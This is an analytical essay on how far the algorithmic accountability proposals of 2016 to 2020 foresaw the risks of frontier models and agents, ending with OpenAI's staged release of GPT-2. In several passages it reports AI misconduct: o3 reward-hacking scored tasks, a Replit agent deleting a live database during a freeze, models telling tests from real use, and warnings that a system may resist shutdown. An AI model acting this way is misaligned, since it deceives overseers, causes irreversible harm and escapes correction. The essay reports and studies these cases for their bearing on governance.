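# How well the algorithmic accountability proposals of 2016 to 2020 anticipated the risks of frontier AI models

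## The accountability proposals and how to judge their foresight

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build or use an algorithmic system to report, explain and justify what it does, and to answer for its harms. The idea took shape between 2016 and 2020. The accountability proposals are the principles, frameworks, bills and technical papers that researchers, campaigners and legislators published on it in those years. They covered automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail, or helps a human make them.

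By 2026, the AI risks that drew the most attention came from models that can do many kinds of work, write and run software for hours with little supervision, and find ways into computer systems. No one was selling such models in 2016. Even so, the proposals had to define what counts as harm, which systems a rule should cover and what a company should have to do. Such choices can work well or badly when the technology changes.

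### Scores in courts, credit, hiring and welfare

In February 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal, and the prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail. But the judge saw that a computer program had rated Zilly a high risk for future violent crime, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, told Zilly's story and reported that judges in nine US states received such scores at sentencing. Northpointe, which sold the program, based the scores on 137 questions and kept the calculation secret. The reporters also found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals more often than white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputed.

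The White House took up the same worry in a report in May 2016, the month ProPublica published its investigation. *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the White House's announcement of case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. According to Nextgov (2016), in *White House: If Unchecked, Big Data Could Lead to Discrimination*, the report said that lenders could use phone bills, schooling and social media connections to score people with no credit history, but that the same data could deepen existing gaps between groups.

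The best-known failure was in hiring. Amazon's engineers trained an experimental tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down any résumé containing the word "women's". Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the company removed the effect for particular terms, could not rule out that the tool would discriminate in other ways, and disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

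Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, did the most harm and used the simplest software. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system treats that amount as undeclared earnings and issues a debt notice. The recipient then had to disprove the debt. Shah, in *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, puts the money wrongly recovered at A$746 million, from 381,000 people. The error lay in dividing yearly income evenly across fortnights, which needed no machine learning.

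Not all of these stories came before the proposals. Reuters published the Amazon story two years after the first principles appeared, and Robodebt was running when most of the proposals came out. But the stories fit a pattern that Garfinkel (2017) described at the time in *American Scientist*, in which an organisation with power over people uses proprietary software that outsiders have no right to inspect, and the people affected often have no right to appeal.

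### An actor, a forum and consequences

Scholars of algorithms took up a definition of accountability from a study of European government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defined it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences such as fines, dismissal or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. For example, an ombudsman exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

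Bovens insisted on the last element because without it an actor merely hands over information. Robodebt shows why he was right. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted with it until November 2019. During those three years many people asked questions and passed judgement, but none of them could make the department stop.

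Transparency alone also falls short of this definition, since a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular examining it. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, argued that the debate about algorithms treated opacity as the problem and openness as the cure, and paid too little attention to who owes an explanation, to whom, and under what norms. She also thought Bovens's account was too static for a young field. In her view, even if a company denies that it owes anyone an explanation, public demand for one can help create the obligation.

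Two other extensions of the basic model matter for software. Many people build and run an algorithmic system, so a 2020 review by the media scholar Maranke Wieringa, summarised in *Computer Says No* (2021), described a "networked account" in which several actors owe explanations at different stages of the system's life. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party beside actor and forum, because a regulator and a company can satisfy each other while the people harmed get no redress. *Accountability Capture* (2025) still builds on the basic model.

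Bovens described accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers after the fact, though he allowed that the prospect of having to answer also prevents misconduct. Answering afterwards is tolerable when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank can reconsider. It is much less tolerable when the harm is large and irreversible.

### The FAT/ML principles and the texts around them

The proposal that states the common ground most compactly came out of FAT/ML, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, a series of research workshops that began in 2014. A working group at a seminar in Germany drafted it in July 2016. The thirteen authors, mostly academics, with one each from Microsoft and Google, started from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, so that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms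 and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues set out five principles:

- Responsibility: give people a visible way to seek redress, and name someone inside the organisation who must remedy problems in good time.
- Explainability: be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, to users and others affected in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: identify, log and describe sources of error and uncertainty, so that people can understand the expected and the worst-case results.
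- Auditability: let interested third parties probe and review how the algorithm behaves, through documentation, technical access and terms of use that permit it.
- Fairness: make sure that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across groups such as races or sexes.

The July draft had seven principles. The authors dropped privacy and human experimentation from the final list, saying others had covered them well.

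To put the principles into practice, they proposed a social impact statement, which an algorithm's creators write at the design stage, revisit before and after launch, and publish when the system launches. Much of the statement is concrete. The team names a responsible person and plans how to retire the system. It checks a random sample of its data by hand and publishes the error rate, tests how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs, and calculates false positives and false negatives separately for different groups. It also gives outside researchers an interface for querying the system.

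Measured against Bovens, the statement has an actor and an explanation but only a vague forum (the public and "interested third parties"). It sets no consequences, so a firm that ignored all five principles would have broken no rule. That omission was deliberate. *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016) presented the principles to a wider readership that November, and the blog post *Making algorithms accountable* quotes its explanation of responsibility: "This is not a statement about legal responsibility". Diakopoulos and Friedler meant redress, public dialogue and someone inside the company with the authority to change things.

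The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, went a little further. In January 2017 its US policy council issued the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), which has seven principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (a record of where training data came from), auditability, and validation and testing. Most are worded softly. For example, regulators should "encourage" redress, and institutions are "encouraged" to explain. The accountability principle is firmer. It holds institutions responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use even when nobody can explain in detail how those algorithms reach their results, so a bank could not escape blame by saying that its model was a black box. Garfinkel, who co-chaired the responsible working group, wrote that ACM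 modelled the list on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over forty years. That origin helps to explain why the list focuses so much on individuals who want to challenge a file or score held on them.

Other texts addressed particular parts of the problem. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) listed what organisations might disclose about an algorithm, from the people in charge to its error rates. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force from 2018, gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, designed an assessment process for public agencies. In 2019 members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies assess their own systems.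 Computer scientists proposed standard documentation for datasets, called datasheets, in 2018 and for trained models, called model cards, soon after. In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues described how a company could audit its own systems before release.

Dissent also came from within the field. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire in the manner of Swift, describes an algorithm that selects elderly people for processing into nutritious slurry, and then improves the system until it is fair, accountable and transparent. Its point is that a checklist about how a system treats people relative to one another can leave out whether anyone should build the system.

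### General-purpose models, agents and dangerous capabilities

Unlike a loan-scoring model, which does one thing, a general-purpose model can do many tasks its developer never specified, such as translating contracts and writing software. Its developer trains it on broad data, such as a large part of the text on the internet. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. With general-purpose models, these are often different companies.

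An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. Someone sets a task, and the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. Agents have improved very quickly. In February 2026 the second *International AI Safety Report* found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

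A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the model acts wrongly. The standard example is breaking into computer systems. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the same report, says that agents had reached the top five per cent in cybersecurity competitions. A model can have this capability before any harm occurs, and the capability has legitimate uses, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

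### A loan scorer and a coding agent

Two invented cases make the distance between the two periods easier to see.

In 2018 a bank wants to automate small loans. It trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model uses each new applicant's income, employment, address history and perhaps phone-bill payments to produce an estimate *p* of the probability that the person will default. If a good loan earns the bank 1,000 and a bad one costs it 9,000, the bank expects to gain 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and to lose 9,000 × *p*. It breaks even at *p* = 0.1 and refuses anyone above that. The bank will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid and accept people who default, and moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. Diakopoulos pointed out that whoever tunes such a classifier is making a value judgement about whose losses matter. The case is still well defined, because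 the bank knows what the model is for, every output concerns a named applicant, and a refused applicant who learns of the model knows where to complain.

In 2026 a software company rents a general-purpose model and runs it as a coding agent. An engineer asks it to find out why a payments service keeps crashing. The agent reads the code, searches the web, installs a package, rewrites two files and runs the tests until they pass. Along the way it finds a password in a configuration file that would give it access to a customer database outside its task. Another customer, a criminal, asks the same model to find a way into someone else's payments service. Neither event looks much like a decision about a person. The model's developer cannot list everything its customers will do with the model, and its own staff had used it internally for months before release. The software company did not train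 the model and has few ways to examine it. A third customer, a bank, could also use the model to score loan applicants.

### Hazard, scope and instrument

There are three tests of whether a text anticipated a risk, and a text can pass one and fail another. The hazard test is whether the text named the danger. The scope test is whether its rules, applied as written, would have covered the system that later posed the danger. The instrument test is whether the tool it proposed, such as an audit, a published statement or a right of appeal, works on that danger.

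Consider a suggestion that Diakopoulos made for freedom-of-information law. Members of the public would submit a test dataset, the government would have to run it through its algorithm, and the results would come back. Submit two records that differ only in race, and unequal results reveal discrimination without anyone having to publish source code. The hazard is named and the instrument is sound. But the rule would bind only government, so the bank's loan scorer lies outside its scope. (He favoured compulsory disclosure or routine audits for credit scoring, but as a separate matter.)

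Conversely, a generous reading of the FAT/ML social impact statement covers the coding agent but not the hazard. The statement assigns duties to "algorithm creators" in general and leaves its terms "purposefully under-specified" so that they apply broadly. But its question about worst cases concerns errors and their effects, and an agent that competently does what a criminal asks has not made an error.

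ACM's statement called for institutions to record models, data and decisions so that someone could audit them where harm is suspected. ACM had lending and hiring in mind, not agents, but an investigator would also want such a record, covering every command, after the agent had used that stray password. ACM's testing principle is weaker. It covers any model an institution uses, but it relies on a model behaving in tests as it does in use, and BISI reports that models have been learning to tell the two apart.

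### What was knowable, and when

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. It is a danger in judging these proposals, because in 2026 it is easy to forget how little of today's AI existed in 2016. The best protection is a timeline of what any attentive reader could have known at each date.

- Early 2016: software was already writing thousands of company earnings reports each quarter for the Associated Press. Diakopoulos opened his article with it. The programs filled out stories from structured data and could do little else.
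- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.
- June 2016: researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on accidents that learning systems might cause while pursuing badly specified goals.
- June 2017: Google researchers described the transformer, the network design on which later language models rest.
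- February 2018: a group of researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed AI-assisted hacking.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model that it at first withheld in full for fear of misuse.
- January 2020: OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power.
- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, which could attempt new tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

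Failing to mention general-purpose models should therefore count against a proposal more in 2020 than in 2016. No such models were on the market in November 2016, but by the summer of 2020 leaving them out was a choice, or at least an oversight. It would be unreasonable to mark down a text from either year for failing to describe agents that could do a day's programming, since these were not available to anyone. By 2018, however, a reader could have known that serious researchers expected capable systems to cause accidents and help attackers.

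A more basic objection is that the proposals were never meant as forecasts. They addressed software that was already lengthening people's prison sentences. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues said their goal was to help developers and product managers, and the White House said its report was meant to identify problems and prompt conversation. The closest ACM's material comes to a prediction is a line in the press release *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), which cites industry forecasters who expected automated decision-making to increase. On this view, it would be somewhat unfair to judge the proposals as failed forecasts.

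The objection mostly holds for hazards, and a text deserves blame only for ignoring a danger that others had already made public. It is much weaker for scope and instruments, because a rule stays in place while the technology changes. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides which future systems it will reach, even without thinking about them. A drafter did not need to imagine GPT-3 to notice that "decisions about individuals" is narrower than "serious harm". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. The accountability proposals were early action, so it is fair to ask whether they entrenched the wrong measures.

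Their authors and supporters also kept offering the proposals for new uses. The OECD lists the FAT/ML text in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI but records no use cases for it. ACM submitted its 2017 statement to NIST, the US standards agency, when NIST was preparing a framework for managing AI risk. By 2022 ACM had decided that the statement's seven principles needed replacing, and Clarkson University, where one of the lead authors teaches, announced a successor with nine.

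## Which dangers the documents of the time named

Besides the FAT/ML and ACM principles, governments, companies, charities and university groups had published dozens of lists of AI principles by 2019, and scholars had started to compare them. These comparisons quickly show which dangers people thought worth writing down, though one contains an incorrect finding about catastrophic risk.

### Hagendorff's 21 guidelines

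Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He searched the web and academic databases for documents that tried to map AI ethics as a whole. He excluded texts that were more than five years old, texts about algorithms or big data rather than AI, and texts with a purely national scope, except those of the EU, the United States and China. He kept only a few company policies, which press coverage had made well known. The exclusion of texts about algorithms would explain why ACM's statement is missing, but not why the FAT/ML principles are included, since their title refers to algorithms.

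He then marked which of 22 issues each document covered. An issue counted if a document gave it at least a paragraph. In documents so short that they consist of brief mentions, a brief mention was enough.

Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 documents. Transparency appeared in 15, and so did safety, which he grouped with cybersecurity. Only two documents discussed protecting whistleblowers. Only one, AI Now's 2018 report, discussed what he called hidden costs, meaning the low-paid work of labeling training data and moderating content, and the energy and raw materials that AI consumes. The FAT/ML principles covered five of the 22 issues, but not safety.

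Hagendorff argued that the popular issues were popular because engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes for them. The record partly supports this, since Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all issued software tools for detecting bias by then. But it can't be the whole explanation, because cutting energy use is also a technical problem, and energy use is much easier to measure than fairness.

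He was most struck by the omission of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or beat people at most kinds of mental work. He wrote that "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats" appeared in none of the guidelines, but four documents in his sample mention such dangers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference of AI researchers, call for planning and mitigation of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact (Principle 21). They also demand strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves (Principle 22). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close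 to AGI first, and to help that project instead. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) address the risks of AGI and superintelligence in only one clause, which encourages continuous research into them.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the fourth document, goes furthest. This draft by committees of the engineers' professional body has a chapter on general AI and superintelligence. The chapter's committee warned that a system with a slightly wrong goal does more damage the more capable it is. Such a system may also try to gather resources and stay switched on, since both help with almost any goal. The committee recommended that operators be able to shut down and modify a system without the system resisting, and that developers test risky systems in closed environments but rely on containment only as a fallback. It thought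 safety would be hard to add later, and gave the example of the C programming language, whose designers saved memory by marking the end of a piece of text in a way that attackers were still exploiting decades later. The committee also wanted review boards of impartial experts, with special reviews if a system greatly outperformed expectations, rapidly improved itself or resisted correction.

Hagendorff's claim is hard to defend under his own rules. The first three documents are short enough for a brief mention to count (the charter has 441 words), and IEEE gave the subject a chapter. The Asilomar principles also mention "existential threats", a phrase he used, almost word for word. His word "malevolent" leaves some room for a defence, since none of these texts expects an AI to bear anyone ill will. His table has no row for the subject, so he did not have to check each document for it.

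The journal version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), adds AI Now's 2019 report, bringing the total to 22 guidelines. The number of guidelines covering each topic rises to 18 for privacy and for fairness, three for whistleblowers and two for hidden costs, and stays at 17 for accountability. Hagendorff still wrote that the guidelines did not discuss general AI, but he no longer called the omission striking. He listed it among omissions "that can be justified", because the technology was "purely speculative".

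At least four of the original 21 guidelines discussed the dangers of general AI, though the FAT/ML principles and most of the company lists did not. The danger was therefore publicly known, and some of the people writing about it sat on the same committees as people writing about privacy. But the four texts give no outside forum the power to question a developer and impose consequences, so they offer little accountability in Bovens's sense. OpenAI would work out the details of its promise case by case, and IEEE's review boards would belong to the organisations whose projects they reviewed. The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* dropped the chapter on general AI, along with those on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons", according to its acknowledgements.

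### Why others set general AI aside

In October 2016 the White House published a general report on the future of AI, separate from its May report on big data, that considered long-term concerns about superintelligence. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a Californian research institute working on the subject, quotes the report's conclusion that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The White House argued that the government should adopt nearly the same near-term policies whether or not the concerns were justified, starting with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible. It also asked industry to warn the government when major AI milestones were approaching.

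This argument has some merit, because work on computer security helps against both a careless bank and a hostile agent. It fails where the two kinds of danger need different measurements. For example, an agency could check every credit model in the country for bias without learning whether a general-purpose model can hack into a bank.

Calo (2017), a law professor, left what he called the AI apocalypse to the last part of *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a primer for policymakers. He saw no existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future" and was convinced by two arguments from critics of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous. The first was that researchers had no path to a machine that rivals people in every domain, and that nothing in the literature pointed towards modelling even a lower mammal in full. The second was that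 a superintelligent machine would have no reason to want to dominate the world.

The argument about the missing path was reasonable in 2017, but later events have weakened it. Models that can do many kinds of work arrived without anyone first building an artificial mouse. The argument about domination was weak even then, since the chapter IEEE had published in 2016 did not depend on a desire to dominate. An agent pursuing an ordinary task has a reason to avoid interruption. Whether real systems act on that reason has to be tested, because a lack of malice does not rule it out.

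Calo added that almost all claims of a coming apocalypse came from people without work experience in the field, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Hagendorff cited Calo for the view that "real" experts found strong AI "rather absurd", but had written a few lines earlier that significant parts of the AI community considered general AI and its dangers likely. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues fits that earlier statement better. Its 352 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave a five per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is a low risk but one that few people would call absurd.

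The EU's High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines were also in Hagendorff's sample, could not agree on how to treat long-term concerns about AI. Its draft of December 2018 included a passage on them, with a note that the surrounding section was highly controversial among the members. In the final text of April 2019, general AI and superintelligence appear in a footnote, which says that some people consider them long-term concerns and many others find them unrealistic. The main text says such concerns should be kept in view because of possible "black swans", rare events that nobody expects. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, later complained that it had weakened a list of red lines he had helped to draft, including one on AI that people can no longer understand or control.

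### Accidents and attackers

The most accurate forecasts of the period had little to say about superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They thought it unnecessary to invoke extreme scenarios. Most of their examples involve a cleaning robot, and they sorted the possible accidents into five problems:

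- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster than going round.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every action, so the robot has to learn what they want from limited feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot experiments with mopping strategies, which is fine until it puts a wet mop in a power socket.
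- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking has occurred almost exactly as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described it. In 2025 the evaluation group METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of automatically scored AI research tasks and found that it cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts. In one case, when asked to write a faster program, it searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. Harmful side effects have also occurred. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Oversight became difficult in practice once agents started producing more code than their users could read. Safe exploration has mattered less than the paper suggested, probably because developers train language models on text and in simulated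 settings, where mistakes do no physical damage.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents in AI systems and explicitly left fairness, privacy and abuse to others. The FAT/ML group, which was drafting its principles at almost the same time, in July 2016, left out accidents of this kind. Enough had been published on both subjects for each group to know about the other's. They had divided the work, and nobody was responsible for considering both sets of risks.

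*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, examined how AI would help attackers over about the next five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, to enable new ones, and to make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. They grouped the threats into digital, physical and political. Hagendorff included the report in his sample and noted that it was unusual, because hardly any guideline discussed automated propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud.

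The forecasts about impersonation came true quickly. In 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company, and in 2024 a deepfaked video call cost the engineering firm Arup about US$25 million. The forecast about hacking took more than five years to come true. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done most of the work itself. The physical scenarios, such as a cleaning robot carrying a bomb to a finance minister, have proved the least accurate. Armed forces now use large numbers of cheap drones with some autonomy, but terrorists have not taken up robots in the way the report described. Faked audio and video became common in politics, but researchers who studied the 2024 elections found little sign that they had changed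 the results.

The report also advised researchers to consider misuse before publishing, and OpenAI cited concerns about misuse when it held back GPT-2 a year later. The accountability proposals contain no similar advice. They deal with how an organisation treats the people its own system makes decisions about, which leaves out a stranger who uses the system to attack someone else.

### What the accountability authors saw coming

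Writers on accountability were better at identifying harms that institutions cause, including harms in welfare. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described how Indiana automated its welfare applications and turned down a million of them in three years. Hagendorff cited her on how people give computer decisions great authority and then ignore individual circumstances. In October 2019 Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". He discussed Robodebt and SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible fraud. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in February 2020.

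In a larger Dutch scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. It had used a model since 2013 to score applications for risk, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

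Strictly speaking, nobody predicted either scandal, because Australia was already issuing Robodebt notices and the Netherlands was already pursuing parents when most of the warnings appeared. But the warnings came before either government admitted fault, and they correctly identified the mechanism as a combination of a crude rule, a presumption of guilt and officials who trusted the computer's output. The departments could have avoided most of the damage by acting on them.

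Concern about hidden labour also proved justified, although only one or two of the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed mentioned it. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could make its models less toxic. Critics were also right to raise energy use, but at least one of their estimates was far too high. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that developing one language model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Google researchers later calculated that the figure for the search was 88 times too high. Total energy use still grew, because companies trained far larger models and hundreds of millions of people began to use them. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5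 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

Concentrated power is the one danger that both camps named. OpenAI promised in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and under the Future of Life Institute text, superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Calo made the more practical point that a government without its own experts must either rely on the self-interested word of private firms or do nothing. A regulator facing a frontier developer is in much the same position. Hagendorff noticed a related gap in the guidelines he reviewed, none of which mentioned that companies pay for much of the university research on AI.

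OpenAI later changed its emphasis. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, the company acknowledges that its influence on the world has grown a great deal in a few years. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the new text gives more space to jobs and the sharing of wealth, whereas the charter emphasized long-term risk and the safe development of AGI. This brings OpenAI's published principles closer to what its critics were writing about in 2018.

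The least noticed of the good forecasts concerns emotional reliance on machines. Calo wrote that people respond to talking software as though it were human, and that companies could use this to influence children and other vulnerable people. He was thinking of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and thought that the emotional responses even simple AI can trigger needed much more study. The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has a full chapter on software that senses or stirs emotion, and says that such systems should not cause harm by "amplifying or dampening human emotional experience". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. With some 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. A rule for automated decision systems would not have covered them,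 because ChatGPT was not built to make decisions about them.

### How far ethics and safety research grew apart

In 2016 one IEEE volume had chapters on both personal data and superintelligence. The two subjects have since become largely separate fields, usually called AI ethics and AI safety, and two recent studies have measured how separate they are.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select the 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. In that network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors with the same label, well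 above what chance would produce. The links between the fields depended on few people. About five per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of those links, and removing the 300 best-connected authors raised the share of same-label collaborations to 90.5 per cent.

In their own table, 51 per cent of the authors in the network are labelled "mixed". A single keyword from the other field was enough for that label, so many of these people may be specialists who once used a borrowed term. Even so, about half of the regular authors have at least touched on both subjects, so the field is less divided than the headline figure suggests.

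Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 ethics papers, the complete output of the field's two main conferences since 2018, and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read the full texts and scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. On these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers were classed as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or try to bridge the two.

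Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, which is too strong for what they counted. Someone who publishes a better way to measure bias in hiring software without mentioning superintelligence has not refused anything, since most papers in any science ignore neighboring fields. Their finding that the two fields share core concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, is more informative. Two groups that work on the same problem without reading each other's papers will probably duplicate some of the work.

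### The distraction argument

Part of the hostility between the fields comes from a claim as old as the accountability proposals. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Calo repeated the point a year later with policymakers and research funding in mind, though he accepted that any risk to humanity deserves some thought. Roytburg and Miller describe the later form of the argument as a charge of "deferred justice", meaning that society puts off fairness for people AI harms today until it has dealt with a danger that may never come.

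Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

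This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about so much at once. It is weaker evidence against what Calo feared, because a survey respondent can worry about two things without giving up either. A parliamentary committee has limited sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget, so for them a new priority may well displace an old one.

The research record also gives little support to the distraction argument. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety research did not crowd ethics out of the big conferences, although ethics research might have grown faster without it. In the years when legislators and professional bodies were writing the accountability proposals, fairness got more attention than safety. Of the 21 guidelines that Hagendorff first compared, 17 dealt with fairness and about four with the dangers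 of general AI.

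## The decision to release a model

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it in full. AI researchers normally put their models online for anyone to copy, a practice that Toby Shevlane, who wrote an Oxford dissertation on the subject, calls routine and expected. GPT-2 was the only case from 2016 to 2020 in which a developer had to justify in public what it did with a general-purpose language model.

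OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. By predicting one word after another, the model could continue a passage for a page or more. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). OpenAI called its decision about the release an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

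### Four versions in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of how it released GPT-2. The model came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI treated size as a rough measure of danger. It released the smallest version first and watched what people did with each one before deciding on the next, a process it called staged release.

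| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Technical paper | No score |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First report, model-sharing contract | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Better detector, model card | 6.91 |

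Four research partners got early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked for statistical traces of machine-written text.

The credibility scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain. OpenAI used each version to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain then added the three ratings and rescaled the total. The scores for the two largest versions were too close for the survey to distinguish. Some readers suspected fake news, but none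 wrote that a machine might be the author. OpenAI reported that in an earlier test with hand-picked samples, 72 per cent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles.

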